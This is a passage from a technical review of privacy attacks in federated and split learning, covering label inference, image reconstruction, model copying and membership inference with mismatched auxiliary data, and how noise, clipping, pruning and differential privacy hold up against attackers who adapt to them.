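Adding synthetic images fixed much of the problem. Wu and colleagues converted the images from the other classes into frequency components, which describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across an image. They measured the mean and variance of these components, drew random values with the same statistics, and converted those values back into images. The last row of the table shows the result. When they matched the statistics of individual pixels instead, the error without a defence was 0.045 rather than 0.015. The network apparently benefited from data with the general structure of photographs, even without recognisable content.

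Even with this fix, the errors were about 1.6 to 4 times as high as with auxiliary images from the same distribution. (The paper states that this version beats the generator-based search under every defence, but under pruning its error is slightly higher, at 0.045 compared with 0.043.)

For text, Wu and colleagues replaced real sentences with words drawn independently according to how often they occur. The table gives the share of private words that the attack recovered in the correct position.

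| Task and auxiliary data | No defence | Only signs sent | 99% pruned | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification, real text | 62% | 64% | 59% | 54% |
| Sentence classification, random words | 52% | 51% | 39% | 38% |
| Next-word prediction, real text | 90% | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| Next-word prediction, random words | 91% | 88% | 86% | 90% |

The next-word results are directly relevant to estimating labels, because the private words are also the labels in that task. Random words worked better than real text, perhaps because the network could not infer words from their neighbours and had to learn to recover each one from the gradient. The test was easy in other respects, since the server knew the word frequencies, which kept label shift small, and each gradient came from a single passage of 16 words.

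### Recovering images in split learning

In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), Xu, Yang and colleagues recover a client's images in split learning. The client runs the lower layers and sends their outputs to the server, which trains the rest of the model. The server doesn't know the client's parameters or the design of its layers, and it cannot run its own images through them. The attack, called FORA, works around this with a substitute:

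1. During the joint training, the server trains a substitute for the client's layers on public images. It adjusts the substitute until its outputs resemble those the client sends.
2. After training, the server runs the public images through the substitute and trains another network to turn the outputs back into images.
3. The server applies this network to the outputs that the client sent in the last round.

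In step 1, the server trains a discriminator network to tell the two sets of outputs apart, and trains the substitute to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies. The server also transforms both sets with several kernel functions and reduces the distance between their averages.

The next table shows how the choice of public images affected the reconstructions. The score is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Each public set had 5,000 images when the private data was CIFAR-10 and 10,000 when it was the celebrity faces.

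| Private images | Public images | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same ten classes | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 without living things | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 without non-living things | 0.732 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | CelebA test set | 0.777 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Another set of faces (FFHQ) | 0.476 |

Taking the auxiliary data from a different dataset made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 but made the results much worse for the faces. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size. Xu and colleagues removed the images that appeared in both sets, but the remaining ones are still a fairly close match. The two face datasets were a poor match even though they contain the same general kind of data, and the researchers suggest that they may differ more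 in how the photographers or curators selected, cropped and aligned the pictures.

The attack could reconstruct images from classes missing from the auxiliary data because it learns how the client's layers transform images, not what each class looks like. Leaving out non-living things harmed the reconstructions more than leaving out living things, perhaps because aeroplanes, ships and trucks vary more in appearance than animals do.

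The number of images mattered less. Halving the public sets barely changed the results, and reconstructions made with a fifth of the images lost some detail but kept their outlines. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the server needs data of the same type as the client's, and they leave open what an attacker could do without knowing that type.

Step 1 partly corrects for feature shift because the server can compare its outputs with real outputs from private images. A server in ordinary federated learning receives only an update, so it cannot make this comparison.

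### Copying a client's model with unrelated images

*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that tries to copy a client's whole model. In this form of federated distillation, the public images have no labels and clients share their output scores, or logits. The server has no access to the client's model design or private data, and it can't choose the public images.

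The attack trains an imitation to produce the same outputs as the client. Its target for each image is a weighted average of the client's recent outputs, in which later rounds count more:

$$\hat p^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{\sum_{k=T-T_0}^{T} k}\; p^{\,t} .$$

Here $T$ is the current round and $T_0$ is the number of earlier rounds included. In one setting, including three earlier rounds instead of none raised the imitation's accuracy on private test images from 69.0% to 71.3%. Including a fourth did not help further.

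Wan and colleagues control the distance between public and private data by mixing them. A share $\rho$ of the public set comes from the private distribution and the rest from an unrelated dataset. For any model $m$, they bound the difference between its error rates on the mixed and private data:

$$\bigl|\epsilon_{\text{mix}}(m) - \epsilon_{\text{priv}}(m)\bigr| \;\le\; (1-\rho)\left(\tfrac12\, d(\text{priv},\text{pub}) + \lambda\right) .$$

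The term $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest difference between the two datasets in how often any two models in the chosen family disagree. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both datasets. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the public data becomes like the private data and the bound falls to zero.

The bound gives only a maximum for the difference in error, so it does not show that unrelated data protects the client or that copying gets steadily easier as $\rho$ rises. It also assumes that every public image has a correct label in the private task, which is hard to interpret when the task is to read house numbers and the image shows a frog.

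The experiments say more about the risk. The private data were photographs of house numbers, and the table gives accuracy on private test images.

| Public images | Client's model | Copied model |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers ($\rho = 1$) | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ($\rho = 0$) | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet ($\rho = 0$) | 51.1% | 53.5% |

The copy learned to read digits from the client's responses to unrelated pictures. Clients also learn from the group's outputs on the public data, so using these pictures instead of house numbers made the client's own model less accurate. The copy's accuracy fell by about as much, mainly because the original was worse. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the copy makes the same predictions as the original. To make copying harder, Wan and colleagues propose FedLP, which alters the outputs before clients send them.

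### Mismatched shadow data in membership inference

Shadow models were introduced for membership inference, where mismatched shadow data can lead the attacker to expect the wrong level of confidence from the target model.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) tested this mismatch with CINIC-10. The shadow model was trained on 30,000 images from the CIFAR-10 part, and the target model on 30,000 from the ImageNet part. Both parts had the same classes, so they differed mainly in their features. All the individual attacks did significantly worse than without the mismatch, but combining several still worked better than using any one alone.

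*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2025) examines a more severe case, in which the attacker has no examples of the class in question. For instance, an auditor checking a model for child abuse images usually cannot legally collect such images to train shadow models.

The researchers removed one class at a time from the shadow data and measured the share of training examples the attacks found at a 1% false-alarm rate, where guessing would find 1%. On CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, a leading shadow-model attack found an average of 1.4% of the training examples from the missing class. The attack did poorly because a shadow model trained without a class gives that class almost no probability. When the target model gives the class a normal probability, the attacker mistakes this for a sign that the example was in the training data.

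Quantile regression, an alternative to the shadow-model attack, runs public examples through the target model itself. A separate network then learns to predict, for each example, a score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. This works across classes if the features that affect the target's confidence are similar. The method found 3.8% of training examples on average, and on individual classes it found up to 11 times as many as the shadow-model attack. On ImageNet, it also found 3.8% when the attacker had only a tenth of the classes, about half of what it found with all of them. Thaker and colleagues show that measuring the target directly can work much better than imitating it, although both approaches still missed most training examples.

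*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) also keeps its models closer to the target, by training them to imitate it. Their predictions matched the target's confidence scores better than ordinary shadow models' predictions did.

Mismatched data can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes how, when members and non-members come from different distributions, an attack can score well by telling the distributions apart, without detecting anything about training. In a simulation with 2,000 shifted non-members, the uncorrected results exaggerated the attack's success, and a statistical correction made them consistent with results without a shift.

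Auxiliary data that matches the private data too closely can also bias an evaluation. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show that drawing all the shadow datasets from one fixed pool inflates estimates of a model's vulnerability to membership inference. Tests of label inference may have a similar bias when simulated clients and victims share a pool, as they may have in the experiments by Ma and colleagues.

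Researchers can also give an attacker too much information when they tune the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) compares two ways to set the threshold for calling an example a member. The optimistic way uses the target's predictions on its own data, with the correct answers known. The realistic way takes the median threshold from 255 shadow models, but these thresholds were unstable when the attacker allowed very few false alarms. In label inference, choosing the best type of dummy image for each dataset gives the attacker a similar unfair advantage.

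### Do these results apply to labels?

The results on images probably make label inference look more robust to feature shift than it is. Learning To Invert recovered one to four images at a time, and the full gradient of a single example contains a lot of information about it. A label attack that uses only the last layer's gradient needs an estimate of the model's average prediction from another source. If that estimate is slightly wrong and the model is accurate, the estimated label proportions can be far off, whereas a reconstructed image with small errors may still be easy to recognise.

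The next-word results show that a network can learn to infer labels from gradients even when its training text is unrealistic. Attackers who train a network to predict label proportions might also succeed with unrealistic data, and a few examples that resemble the private data might help them as much as they helped Wu and colleagues. But the next-word tests used single passages, while a client's update may combine thousands of examples and many training steps.

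Model copying is less relevant to ordinary federated learning, where the server already has the shared model. Even a perfect copy would not reveal how that model responds to private images the server has never seen. In federated distillation, by contrast, attacks using unrelated public images have recovered both a client's model and its label proportions.

Membership inference is the closest comparison, because it also depends on how confident the attacker expects the model to be. The CINIC-10 result suggests that feature shift can make an attack much less accurate even when the classes match. But label attacks average over many examples instead of classifying each one, so they may be less sensitive than membership attacks to random differences between images, though not to consistent ones.

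CINIC-10 would also allow a direct test on labels. Clients could hold CIFAR-10 images while the server uses either other CIFAR-10 images or ImageNet pictures of the same classes. If both auxiliary sets were balanced and equal in size, any difference in accuracy would come mainly from the features. Running RLU at several stages of training would show whether the difference grows as the model improves. The researchers could measure $S$ on both datasets and use the error formula to check whether the change in the table explains the loss of accuracy.

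## How standard defences fare against an attacker with auxiliary data

Clients can make their labels harder to infer by altering or hiding their updates, or by training on altered labels. Altering updates or labels usually makes the shared model less accurate, because the server uses the same numbers that leak the labels to update the model. An attacker with auxiliary data can apply the same defence to its own examples and learn what the altered updates look like. Many published tests don't include this kind of attack, so they may make a defence look stronger than it is.

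### What each defence does to the label signal

In the simplest case, the server calculates a label count as $N_i = B(\bar p_i - g_i)$. Most defences change or hide the gradient $g_i$.

A client can add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the gradient. If the noise raises a class's bias gradient by 0.1, the attacker's estimate of that class's share falls by 0.1. However, attackers who add up the weight gradients can cancel much of the noise. Suppose the last layer has $h$ inputs with an average activation of $\bar a$. For each class, the sum contains a signal of about $h \bar a\, g_i$ and noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt h$. Dividing by $h\bar a$ leaves an error in $g_i$ of only

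$$\frac{\sigma}{\bar a \sqrt h} .$$

With 400 inputs and an average activation of 0.5, noise of 0.1 produces an error of 0.01.

Clipping limits the gradient's overall length to a bound $\beta$:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g\rVert / \beta)} .$$

When clipping shrinks a gradient, it scales every entry by the same factor, so the signs and ratios stay the same. In the earlier batch of eight, with label counts of 5, 2 and 1, suppose clipping shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its length. The sign rule still finds class 1, but an attacker who ignores the clipping would estimate counts of 3.65, 2.60 and 1.75.

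Clipping and noise together can provide differential privacy. Clipping limits how much any data can change the update, and the noise hides changes of that size. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set of results $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta .$$

The privacy budget $\epsilon$ bounds how much one unit can change the probability of any result, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A budget of 1 lets the probability change by a factor of about 2.7, and a budget of 10 by a factor of about 22,000. The unit can be one example, one label or all of a client's data, and this choice matters a great deal for label proportions.

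Pruning, also called gradient compression, replaces the smallest entries with zeros. The remaining entries keep their exact values and often reveal the most about common labels. For a single example, the bias gradient of the correct class is as large as all the others combined, so pruning removes it last. In the version that Wainakh and colleagues tested, clients also save the small entries and add them up over several rounds until they are large enough to send. An attacker who follows a client for long enough may therefore receive some of the missing information.

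Encrypting the output layer hides $g_i$, although the GDBR attack can estimate it from an unencrypted layer below. Encrypting the whole update would prevent this, but Wainakh and colleagues point out that it would also stop the server from checking whether an update is useful or harmful.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update by showing the server only the sum of all updates. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, however, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) recovered every client's label counts by having a malicious server send each client a differently altered model.

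Finally, a client can replace some of its labels at random before training. Even a perfect attack on the gradient then recovers only the altered labels, but an attacker can often still work out the original proportion of each label.

### LLG+ against noise, clipping and pruning

Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG+, their attack with auxiliary data, on handwritten digits and an untrained network. They attacked one client's update in a single round. To measure the cost of each defence, they separately trained a model with it until the model stopped improving. These are the main results:

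| Defence | Model accuracy, one batch per update | Attack | Model accuracy, ten batches per update | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | Above guessing | 94.5% | Above guessing |
| Noise of 0.1 | 89.9% | Above guessing | 91.4% | Above guessing |
| Noise of 1 | At most 10.1% | Above guessing | At most 13.5% | Above guessing |
| Clipping at 1, noise of 0.1 | At most 52.4% | Below guessing for batches over 16 | 52.5% | Near 20% for larger batches |
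| Pruning 80% | 91.9% | Below guessing for batches of 4 or more | 89.3% | Ineffective at all batch sizes |

Noise alone made the model nearly useless before it stopped the attack. With noise of 1, the model barely did better than guessing among the ten digits, but LLG+ still estimated the private labels better than guessing would. One likely reason is that LLG+ adds up many entries for each class, which cancels some of the noise, while training has to use every noisy entry separately.

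Noise protected single-batch updates better when the batch was small. In a small batch, most classes are absent and their gradients are close to zero, so a little noise can turn them negative and make the classes appear present. When clients trained on ten batches, most classes appeared in at least one of them, and the amount of noise had no clear effect.

Clipping gradients to a length of 1 and adding noise of 0.1 defeated the attack in most settings, but the resulting model was right only about half the time. Clipping makes the same noise more damaging because it shrinks the gradient. In a model with 10,000 parameters, noise of 0.1 on each parameter has a total length of about 10, ten times that of the clipped gradient. Averaging over many clients reduces this noise but does not remove it. With a clipping bound of 5, accuracy was 86% to 91%, but only the bound of 1 protected effectively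 against the attack.

The formal privacy guarantee was weak even where the LLG+ attack failed. Wainakh and colleagues estimate a privacy budget of about 11.5 over 100 rounds, which allows a change in the protected data to alter an output's probability by a factor of about 99,000. They give the same figure for all three clipping bounds they tested, although the same noise gives less privacy when the bound is looser. The figure also probably describes the combined update from 100 clients. This attacker sees a single client's update, for which clipping at 1 and adding noise of 0.1 would use a privacy budget of about 90 in one round. A stronger attack might therefore succeed in those cases where LLG+ failed.

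Pruning gave a much better trade-off. Removing 80% of the gradient lowered the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points when updates came from a single batch. When they came from ten batches, removing 40% was enough to stop the attack for batches of eight or more, and the model reached 91.6% accuracy. Wainakh and colleagues conclude that pruning is a practical defence.

LLG+ scored below guessing on pruned gradients, which suggests that the attack was interpreting them incorrectly rather than merely lacking information. LLG+ had measured its impact and offsets on complete gradients, so it miscalculated how many labels a pruned gradient represented.

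### Attackers who allow for the defence

A small adjustment can help a lot, as in the batch of eight, where the bias gradients are −0.225, 0.10 and 0.125. Suppose the client prunes the two gradients with the smallest magnitudes and the attacker knows the model's mean predictions.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient after pruning | −0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated count, treating the zeros as real | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
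| Estimated count, sharing out the missing 0.225 equally | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| True count | 5 | 2 | 1 |

An attacker who treats the pruned zeros as real gradient values gets ten labels for a batch of eight. Because the gradients must add up to zero, the attacker can correct the counts by splitting the missing amount between the two pruned values. The example is favourable to the attacker because those two values happen to be similar, but it shows that pruning doesn't always hide the counts.

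Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, developed a more general way to adapt. Their attack reconstructs private images and works out the defence's settings from the gradients it receives:

- With clipping, it takes the length of each layer's gradient as an estimate of the bound.
- With pruning, it estimates the pruning rate from the share of entries that are zero.
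- With Soteria, a defence that removes some of the features that one layer computes from an image, it uses the zeros in that layer's gradient to identify the missing features.

The attack then searches for an image whose gradient matches the client's after the same treatment. To keep the search realistic, it considers only images from a generator that has learned from public data. If $G(z)$ is the image that the generator produces from the numbers $z$, $T$ the estimated defence and $y$ the client's gradient, the attack minimises

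$$\bigl\lVert y - T\bigl(\nabla \ell(G(z))\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z) ,$$

where $R(z)$ penalises values of $z$ that the generator would rarely receive and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker can copy clipping and pruning in this way, but cannot subtract random noise without knowing the exact values that the client added.

The next table compares the attack with the best of four older attacks on photographs of faces and on ImageNet. The figures are mean squared pixel errors, so a lower figure means a more accurate attack.

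| Defence | Faces, new attack | Faces, best older attack | ImageNet, new attack | ImageNet, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.488 | 0.269 | 0.308 |
| Clipping at 4 | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Pruning 90% | 0.077 | 0.296 | 0.214 | 0.299 |

An older attack did better than the new one under clipping because it compares only the directions of the gradients, which clipping does not change. The new attack did much better on pruned and noisy gradients from face images. It recovered features such as hair colour and head position, but not the exact person.

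Some of this improvement must come from the image generator, which can fill in details that the gradient no longer contains. Li and colleagues changed both the generator and the treatment of the defence, so the comparison does not show how much each change helped. They also used one image per batch and inferred its label with the sign rule, which is much easier than counting the labels in a large batch.

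Even so, their method suggests a way to improve LLG+. The server could read the pruning rate from the client's gradient and prune the gradients of its auxiliary batches at the same rate before measuring the impact and offsets. Until someone tests such an attack, the LLG+ results show only that pruning stops an attacker who doesn't adjust for it.

There is some evidence that labels can survive heavy pruning. In the next-word test by Wu and colleagues, a network trained on pruned gradients recovered most of the private words, which were also the labels, even when the client pruned 99% of the gradient. Pruning 80% was enough to stop LLG+. The test used short passages, however, so the result may not extend to large updates.

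Attackers can prepare for noise in the same way, as Ma and colleagues did by adding noise to their simulated clients. *Fed-Listing* does not say whether its shadow clients also used the defences it tested. The tests used Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. Raising the noise level from 0.5 to 3 lowered the shared model's accuracy from 70% to 47%, and the attack became unreliable only at levels of about 2.5 or more.

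Pruning seems to have worked better than *Fed-Listing* suggests. The attack did worst when clients kept about half of the gradient, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.118 between the true and estimated label proportions. In the main results on Cora, random guesses had a divergence of 0.053 or less for every type of label mix, so the attack had become worse than guessing unless the defence test used a harder mix. The paper nevertheless concludes that existing defences barely weaken the attack unless they severely damage the model. If the shadow clients did not prune their gradients, the pruning test has the same weakness as the LLG+ test.

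For differential privacy, the attack generally improved as the budget rose, except at budgets of 2 and 3. (The paper's summary describes a larger budget as a stronger defence, but a larger budget allows more leakage.)

### Protecting one example or a whole client

Differential privacy for single examples limits what an attacker can learn about any one scan in a hospital's data, but it may not hide that, say, 70% of the scans show pneumonia. In a set of 1,000 scans, changing one scan changes that share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an update can reveal the share quite accurately without revealing much about any one scan.

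Differential privacy is meant to let an analysis reveal useful information about a population. Near, Darais and colleagues describe privacy-preserving analysis this way in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a presentation on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a server attacks a single hospital, the population is that hospital's patients, and the useful information may be what the hospital wants to hide.

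The differential privacy guarantee covers groups of examples, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. If one example has a budget of $\epsilon$, a group of $k$ examples has a budget of $k\epsilon$. Lowering the pneumonia share from 70% to 50% means changing 200 of the 1,000 scans. Even with a strict budget of 0.1 per scan, the budget for the whole change is 20, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 485 million. This bound gives the hospital no meaningful protection for its label proportions.

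A label-level guarantee protects only each example's label, while an example-level guarantee also protects the features. The label-level guarantee is weaker, but it can require less noise. It suits cases where other parties already know the features, as in vertical learning.

Random label changes show how a label-level guarantee can protect individuals but not proportions. Suppose the hospital gives each scan a 20% chance of having its label replaced by the result of a coin toss. Each label the hospital trains on is then correct with probability 0.9, and the privacy budget per label is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. On average, the pneumonia share changes from 70% to

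$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66 .$$

A server that knows the rule and has worked out the altered share can reverse the calculation to get $(0.66 - 0.10)/0.8 = 0.70$. The random changes would typically cause an error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 scans and about 9 points with 16. A server that knew the noise rate could have corrected for the label noise in the EC-LDA experiments the same way.

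Client-level differential privacy covers label proportions. Its definition compares two datasets that differ in everything one client holds, so the results must be about as likely whether 70% or 10% of a hospital's scans show pneumonia. The noise has to hide the client's entire contribution, which is easier with thousands of phones than with ten hospitals because averaging over more clients cancels more of the noise.

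The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the guarantee covers what people can learn from the finished model, but not what the server can learn, because it has already seen each client's original update. To protect itself from the server, a client must add the noise before sending its update. Each client can add less if secure aggregation hides the individual updates, because the server then sees only the total, which contains every client's noise. Li and colleagues note that adding noise at the client removes the need to trust anyone else, but that meaningful worst-case guarantees typically require so much noise that the model often becomes less useful.

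### Recent defences for vertical learning

In vertical learning, the attacker usually wants each person's label, so label-level guarantees address the right problem. Many defences offer no formal guarantee, however, and rely on tests against particular attacks. *LADSG* combines three such defences:

1. The label holder replaces the gradients it returns with random substitutes that have similar statistics.
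2. It trains on softened labels. A second network, the teacher, predicts a probability for each class, and the label holder keeps the $k$ most likely classes. It gives the first a target of $1 - \epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the rest. (This $\epsilon$ is not a privacy budget.)
3. It discards unusually large gradients, to stop attackers who enlarge their updates.

For example, with $k = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the targets are 0.7 for the most likely class and 0.1 for each of the other three.

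*LADSG* tests this combination on six datasets against the three attacks by Fu and colleagues: model completion, its active version and the direct attack. The first two use a small set of auxiliary labels. Without a defence, the attacks scored about 70% to 80%. The paper reports reductions of 30% to 60%, with less than a 5% loss in model accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full defence lowered attack success to 27%, which is still much better than the 10% expected from guessing. The substitute gradients alone lowered it to 29%, and the softened labels alone to 32.5%.

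None of the attackers adapted to the defence, and one that did might be able to exploit the substitute gradients. In the published algorithm, the label holder records the order of the original gradient's entries and rearranges the substitute values to match. If this keeps the lowest value in the same place, an attacker in a system without a top model could look for that value instead of a negative one. The lowest value would usually belong to the class with the highest softened target, which is the teacher's predicted label, so the attack would be about as accurate as the teacher.

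Moving the cut layer, the simpler defence Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, protected labels much less against model completion than against clustering when the label holder took over only one layer. On the house-number dataset, it reduced clustering accuracy from 73% to 41%, but model completion accuracy only from 84% to 81%. Model completion accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on four of the five datasets and by 11.5 points on CINIC-10.

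Attack accuracy also fell further under each of five other defences as the label holder took over more layers: differential privacy, clipping, compression and two methods that disguise the labels. One of these two methods trains the model on soft fake labels, and the other adds extra label dimensions and random noise. To stop model completion, a disguise has to make the classes harder to tell apart. If it only renamed them, the attacker could use its own labelled examples to work out which group belongs to which class.

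Liu and colleagues report that taking over one layer protects labels about as well as the other defences. If this also holds for model completion, then on most of the datasets the other defences did little to stop an attacker with even a small set of auxiliary labels.

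## Whether a defence tuned on one auxiliary distribution holds on another

Defenders can also use shadow models to imitate a client on auxiliary data, attack the imitation, and strengthen the defence until the attack fails. But if the auxiliary data differs from the client's, a defence that protects the imitation may not protect the client. Direct tests of this for label inference are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from the formula for the estimate, tests against better-informed attackers, and research on related attacks.

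### Auditing an imitation of the client

Suppose the operator of a federated system wants to decide how much noise hospitals should add to their updates. The operator has public chest X-rays but can't see the hospitals' scans, and could proceed as follows:

1. Train a copy of the shared model on public scans with a known label mix, to simulate a client.
2. Add noise to the simulated client's update.
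3. Attack the noisy update and compare the estimated share of pneumonia with the true one.
4. Raise the noise until the attacker's typical error reaches a target, such as 0.1.
5. Tell the real hospitals to use that amount of noise.

Noise makes the shared model less accurate, so the operator has a reason to use the lowest noise level that passes. That leaves no margin if a real hospital differs from the simulated one.

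To conclude that the real hospitals are safe, the operator has to assume that:

- noise hides the labels in a real update as well as in the simulated one;
- no real attacker will use a better method than the audit did;
- no real attacker will have better auxiliary data than the auditor.

### Noise that protects the imitation but not the client

As before, let $h$ be the model's average pneumonia probability on healthy scans and $r$ its average healthy probability on pneumonia scans. After one training step, an attacker who knows both can calculate the pneumonia share as $(h - g)/(h + r)$, where $g$ is the bias gradient for pneumonia. If the client adds noise of size $\nu$ to the gradient, the attacker's estimate is off by

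$$\frac{\nu}{h + r} .$$

The noise needed therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. In this example, the model does better on the public scans than on the hospital's:

| | Public scans | The hospital's scans |
|---|---|---|
| $h + r$ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Attacker's error with noise of 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| Noise needed for an error of 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.030 |

The operator would choose noise of 0.008. At the hospital, the attacker's estimate would still be less than three percentage points from the true share with that noise, and the hospital would need almost four times as much noise.

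This happens because the labels affect the gradient more when the model makes more mistakes. Lowering the pneumonia share from 70% to 50% changes the gradient by 0.016 on the public scans and by 0.06 on the hospital scans. Noise of 0.008 can blur the smaller change but not the larger one.

If the model did worse on the public scans instead, the operator would choose too much noise, which would keep the hospital safe but make the shared model unnecessarily inaccurate. This may be the more common mistake, because the shared model learns from the clients' data and will often fit it better than public data. The dangerous case is a hospital whose patients differ so much from everyone else's that the shared model does badly on its scans. If every hospital adds the same amount of noise, that hospital gets the least protection.

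Some evidence suggests that a defence can work on one dataset and not on another. *LEA* tested gradient compression against its label enumeration attack in vertical learning and found that stronger compression lowered the attack's accuracy on handwritten digits but had little effect on breast cancer or credit records. An auditor who tuned compression on the digits could have wrongly expected it to protect the other two datasets. However, *LEA* compared different tasks rather than different sources of data for the same task.

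### Attackers with a better method

Even with perfect auxiliary data, an audit can be misleading if its attack is weak. Suppose the client adds noise of 0.008 to every entry of the last layer's gradient, and the auditor's attack uses only the bias gradient. An attacker who adds up the weight gradients instead, as in the previous section's example, would face only a tenth of the noise, so the error on the public scans would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. The attacker could also average estimates over several rounds. If the noise is fresh each round and the label mix is stable, averaging 16 estimates divides the error by four.

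Researchers have met this problem in property inference, where an attacker estimates a statistic of a model's training data, such as the share of a bank's customers who defaulted on loans. This resembles estimating label proportions, except that the attacker usually has a finished model rather than a client's updates. *Lessons Learned* (2022) tested property unlearning, in which the defender trains an attack and then adjusts the model's parameters until that attack fails. The defence worked against the attacker it was tuned on but not against others. The paper conjectures that such statistics are so deeply embedded in the parameters that another attacker can find them in a different part of the model.

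*Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who responds to the defence. The defender changes the model to make the attack less accurate while keeping the model useful. The attacker then retrains against the changed model, and the two repeat these steps until the model stops changing.

When the attacker retrains, it gives more weight to shadow models that resemble the target. If $F_i$ stands for the parameters or outputs of shadow model $i$, and $F$ for those of the target, the weight among $N$ shadow models is

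$$w_i = N\,\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert F_i - F\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert F_j - F\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)} ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Yang and colleagues designed these weights for distribution shift. In their example, an attacker at Bank A trains shadow models on its own customers and attacks a model from Bank B, whose customers are different. The weights give more influence to the shadow models most like Bank B's model, which can help only if some of the shadow models are similar to it. The attack also assumes that similar models imply similar default rates at both banks, which may not be true if the customers behave differently.

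The main experiment doesn't test this example, because all the data came from one Portuguese bank. Yang and colleagues gave 25,000 of its 45,211 customer records to the defender at random and the rest to the attacker, and repeated this 100 times, so the two sides had different customers from the same distribution. Random splits of this size would typically change the default rate by 0.1 percentage points or less. The attacker had to tell whether the rate was above 5%, and the right answer was probably the same almost every time.

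Image reconstruction gives a clearer example of a weak audit. Before Li and colleagues introduced their attack, an auditor who tried the older attacks on noisy gradients from face photographs would have greatly overestimated how much the noise protected the photographs. Li and colleagues suggest using their attack for audits, but caution that their findings may not extend beyond the defences and datasets they chose.

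A defender could also tune against one attack and hope the protection carries over to others. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) takes this approach for households that use a battery to hide which appliances they are running. It trains the defence against one fixed stand-in attacker and derives a condition under which this also reduces the average risk from a varied group of attackers. The paper explicitly does not guarantee protection against every attacker in the group, so a household facing the strongest one could still be poorly protected.

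### Attackers with better data

The attacker in the hospital example knew how the model responds to the hospital's scans. An attacker with only the public scans would do much worse. Suppose 70% of the hospital's scans show pneumonia and $h$ and $r$ are both 0.15, so the gradient is −0.06. On the public scans, the attacker measures both as 0.04 and calculates a share of

$$\frac{0.04 + 0.06}{0.08} = 1.25 .$$

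A share can't exceed 100%, so the attacker would guess 100% and be 30 percentage points too high, even if the hospital added no noise. An auditor with the same public scans might conclude that the hospital needs no defence. But a rival hospital with similar patients could estimate the share to within about three percentage points, even with noise of 0.008.

Tests of membership inference confirm that mismatched data can make an attack look weak. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks were noticeably less successful when the attacker's training data differed from the target's, especially when the attacker could accept only one false alarm in 1,000. The CINIC-10 test in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* and the missing-class test by Thaker and colleagues support the same conclusion.

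The effect of a mismatch between the attacker's data and the target's depends on the attack. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) compares membership attacks on models that generate artificial records. One attack remained effective when the two datasets differed substantially. Another, tested on bank data, was robust to records from different accounts but more sensitive to noise and to data from a different period. If an auditor ran only the second attack, using old records, and it failed, they might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

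An attacker may not even need well-matched data to defeat a defence, as the image tests by Wu and colleagues showed.

The most direct evidence about labels comes from a defence in *LEA*. The label holder secretly renames the classes, for instance by using "3" for every 7 and "8" for every 3. The model trains on the false names, and the label holder translates its predictions back. An attacker can still group the examples by class but doesn't know which class each group represents.

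A few labelled examples can undo this. Suppose there are $n$ equally common classes, the attacker has grouped the examples perfectly, and its labelled examples cover $k$ of the classes. It can name those $k$ groups and assign the other names at random. On average, a random assignment names one group correctly, however many are left. As long as at least one class is missing, the expected accuracy is therefore

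$$\frac{k + 1}{n} .$$

With ten classes, this is 10% if the attacker has no labelled examples, 50% if the examples cover four classes, and 100% if they cover nine. Having many examples of one class helps much less than having one example of each class.

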